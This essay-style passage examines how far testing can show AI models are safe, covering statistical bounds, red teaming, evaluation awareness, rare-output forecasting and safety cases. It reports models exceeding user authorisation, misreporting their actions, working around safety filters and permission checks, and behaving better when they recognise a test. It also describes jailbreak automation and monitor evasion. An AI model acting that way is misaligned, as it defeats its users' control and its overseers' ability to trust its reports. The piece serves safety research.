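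In the August report, the rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore responds to evidence. But neither summary gives a number for either label, so readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

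Anthropic reports results that count against its own model. In its tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the usual additional safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, though it also helped most often with legitimate security work. The company also set its jailbreak safeguards more strictly than it would like, which blocks some harmless requests but is a sensible response to doubt that testing can't remove.

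### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

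The search found a problem here, which is much easier to interpret than a search that finds none. Seeing a model misreport its actions is enough to show that it can, without a confidence limit. But OpenAI hasn't given the public much to check. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify.

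A model can meet OpenAI's bar for release without passing every test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, so it evidently decides how much failure it will accept and for which uses.

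The failures were also related to an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps trying will more often run into a restriction and look for a way past it. OpenAI will presumably retrain the model and test it again. If it trains the model directly on the failed tests, passing them will be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in similar situations, as with KataGo and the ring attacks.

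### What 10,000 clean runs allow

Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. By the 3/T bound, its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If people use it a billion times, that rate allows up to 300,000 expected failures. The model may be far more reliable than this, but the tests can't show it. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures is at most one, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

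AI developers can run tests in parallel more cheaply than aircraft makers can. At a minute each, three billion runs would take one copy of the model about 5,700 years, but 10,000 copies would finish in seven months. Grading the answers is harder, because people can't read three billion of them and another model has to do it. If the grader detects only half of all failures, 10,000 clean grades support an upper limit on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it never detects some kind of failure, perhaps because it comes from the same family as the tested model and makes the same mistake, no number of clean grades can support an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

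Records of actual use help because they come from the right environment. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. At just under that rate, a billion responses would include nearly 100,000 such cases. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and found no long-term deception in its monitoring.

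How reassuring the low count is depends on how well the monitors work. In separate tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had examined at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The same count would therefore be more convincing for a model less capable in these ways.

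### Tests that resemble use

The limit of 3 in 10,000 holds only for uses that resemble the tests, but people can send a language model any text. Many users write prompts intended to make it fail.

Developers respond by red teaming, which means attacking the model before release. Resisting a test attack can be stronger evidence of safety than handling an ordinary request without failure. Suppose that one real request in a thousand is an attack, that only attacks cause failures, and that a model has resisted 10,000 test attacks. Then at most 3 attacks in 10,000 succeed, and a billion requests would produce about 300 failures instead of 300,000. But this calculation assumes that real attackers are no better than the red team. An automated method for finding jailbreaks, such as *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes, can quickly invalidate it.

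The model can change too, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safety training. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, so the developer's test results may not apply to the version that some users run.

Tests also have to keep up with what people ask models to do. A model's answers to short questions are weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent working alone for a day. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its audit of thousands of simulated situations. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that the model achieved the best scores of any so far and that the testing "still has limits".

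### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model can also behave better in tests than in use, without anyone programming it to. Training rewards good behaviour in artificial situations, and a capable model can often recognise that a situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

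Even a small difference in behaviour between tests and real use can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99 per cent of tests as tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks that it classifies as real. It would classify only about 100 of 10,000 tests as real, and the chance that it passes all of those is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The developer would probably see a perfect record, but the model would misbehave about a million times in a billion real uses. Nobody knows which 100 tests the model classified as real, but only those count towards T, so the true limit is 3 in 100.

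In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an experiment with OpenAI. They trained two of OpenAI's models to reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information or breaking restrictions, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. For o3, the share of runs with covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

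After the training, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Covert actions became more common when they removed the remarks about testing or replaced them with a statement that the situation was real, and less common when they inserted the idea of a test. Schoen and colleagues concluded that awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement. Ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also increased this awareness, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving out the training against covert action.

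Counting how often a model says it is being tested can reveal its awareness of testing only if it mentions what it notices. Anthropic found fewer such remarks from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, than from the previous model. But according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, other analysis by Anthropic and outside groups suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. A falling count may therefore mean that the model recognizes tests less often or that it mentions them less often when it does.

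Anthropic's researchers also find the pattern of numbers inside a model that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. When they did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This method gives a developer better evidence than the model's own account, but the suppression may be incomplete, and a test of the suppression faces the same difficulty as the original test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

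Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, AISI noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A model may attack a target it has identified as simulated but leave a real one alone. AISI still counted the attacks as failures because the instructions had prohibited them. That seems right, because a model that breaks rules whenever it classifies a situation as simulated will eventually misclassify a real one. During 2026, agents from more than one company reached real systems without authorisation.

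### Learning from near misses

A count of passes and failures doesn't show how close each pass came to failing. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one tomorrow. The model computes a probability for every possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular dangerous answer gives the chance of that answer, even if it is far too small for anyone ever to see it happen. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the bad behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, p. When a behaviour can take many forms, they estimate p from repeated samples instead.

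The researchers then look only at the prompts with the highest scores. They use extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. The theory suggests that when the score is −log(−log p), the share of prompts scoring above s falls exponentially as s rises. If the logarithm of that share is plotted against s, the worst prompts lie near a straight line, and extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

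Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts produces the dangerous answer with probability 10⁻¹⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁸. If the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the probability will be 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 10⁻² for the worst of 100,000, and about one in ten for the worst of a million. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answer.

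Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of prompts, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. Most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured value, and the method worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as in the test, a large gain over counting. The line can still bend outside the checked range, and the method assumes that the larger set comes from the same source as the smaller one. It can't predict what an attacker will write, or how a model will behave when a situation stops looking like a test.

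### Estimating a rare output from the inside

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to estimate more directly how often rare outputs occur. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and measured how often each network would rank a given word first as the next word, on random inputs from a precisely defined source. They chose words that ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the network, so plain sampling would usually find no cases. To learn the true frequencies, they ran each network more than four billion times.

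One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose the network produces the word only when two particular words appear in the input, and each appears with probability 1/1,000. The true rate is one in a million. A tester who raises both probabilities to 1/2 will see the output in a quarter of the runs. Each of these runs is (1/500)² as likely under the original probabilities, so the tester multiplies the quarter by 1/250,000 and recovers the true rate. The tester first has to find which words matter, and the estimate will be too low if the search misses them. Wu and Hilton searched by following the network's gradients.

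The other approach needs no example of the rare output. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records the network's internal numbers, and fits a probability distribution to them. Suppose the network outputs the word if a certain score is above 0, and in ordinary runs the score follows a normal distribution with mean −5 and standard deviation 1. The chance of that output is then about 3 in ten million. This estimate is sensitive to the fit, since a standard deviation of 1.1 would make it nearly ten times as high.

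Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop the other approach, because a trigger in a large model may be practically impossible to find, like a password, and a method that relies on finding it would fail. This research is not yet a tool for release decisions. The experiment covered only single-word outputs from tiny networks, and none of the estimates has a proven error limit. In a progress update in late 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC described the more basic goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

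### What a safety case can add

A safety case can bring all this evidence together in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to use such an argument to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan re-examine that idea in light of older practice in safety-critical industries.

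Without a proof, the argument that a model is safe can take several forms. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try. It adds a further kind, for the future, that relies on the advice of trusted AI systems. Inability is the easiest to support, since testers can train a model hard on a dangerous task and see whether it still fails. A red team can test controls by building a model that tries to get past them. The argument from trustworthiness depends most on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

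The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August report consists of eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Four further claims support the one about unknown misalignment. They are based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, the way the current models were trained, and the results of the alignment tests.

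Evaluation awareness makes clean test results weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose the first three supporting claims leave a 10 per cent chance of severe hidden misalignment, and the tests would expose it half the time. Clean tests then lower the chance to about 5 per cent. If a misaligned model usually recognises the tests, so that they would expose it only one time in twenty, the chance stays at about 9.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows, as a list of test scores could not, that a reviewer should first question whether the tests would expose a misaligned model.

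In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run may continue. The model would still be changing, so tests of earlier versions would support the case only weakly. Developers would have to rely more on inability and control, for example by showing that the model can't reach the internet from its training environment and that somebody can stop the run quickly. These claims concern ordinary software and staff, which engineers know better how to check, and some could even be proved.

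Critics reply that a developer who already believes a model is safe will write a safety case that supports that belief. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, a consultancy and the defence ministry had recently completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that they had missed the danger and treated the work as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway. Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 independently written programs, has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

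The same could happen with AI. Spelda and Stritecky see developers' safety claims partly as a way to manage public unease about the gap between what tests show and what people want guaranteed. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, a second opinion that is easy to get but hardly independent. A safety case is more convincing if the developer states in advance which result would stop the release, and if the people who try to break the case work for somebody else, choose their own tests and have more than ten days.
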